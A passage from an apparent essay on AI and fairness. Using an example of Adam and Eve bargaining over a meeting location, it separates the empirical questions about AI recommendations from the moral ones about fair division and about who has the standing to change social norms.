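Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether people would keep going to location 6 by having an AI system recommend it in some communities and location 7 in others, and counting how many pairs still met there a year later. Other experiments could show whether people prefer the largest total when they know a system will enforce it, and whether newer models can tell a norm from a habit. The answers would affect all three approaches. For instance, if location 6 became established and lasted, a system that followed local norms would have to recommend it too.

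No such result could show whether Adam's stronger bargaining position gives him a claim to the extra 6 units. Leibo and colleagues can say that the convention keeps the peace, a follower of Rawls can reply that the peace is unfair to Eve, and both may be right about the facts. Whether a child who cannot bargain should count as a party is also a moral question, and so is what separates a threat from a legitimate alternative. Explaining how the convention evolved would not answer these questions, because a norm's history does not by itself give anyone a reason to follow it.

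The choice of units is partly a value judgment. Researchers could measure how much Adam and Eve would pay for each location, how far they would walk and what gambles they would accept. These measures might give different ratios, and someone would still have to decide which ratio matters for fairness.

People who agree on which division is fair can still disagree about who may bring it about. Adam might come to think location 6 is fairer but still object that a company moved everyone there without asking. Levine and colleagues value contractualism partly because it avoids one party imposing its view on the others, which a developer may be doing by changing a whole society's norm in the name of fairness. A developer who keeps location 7 because it is customary has also made a choice for Eve, and she could fairly object that no one consulted her.
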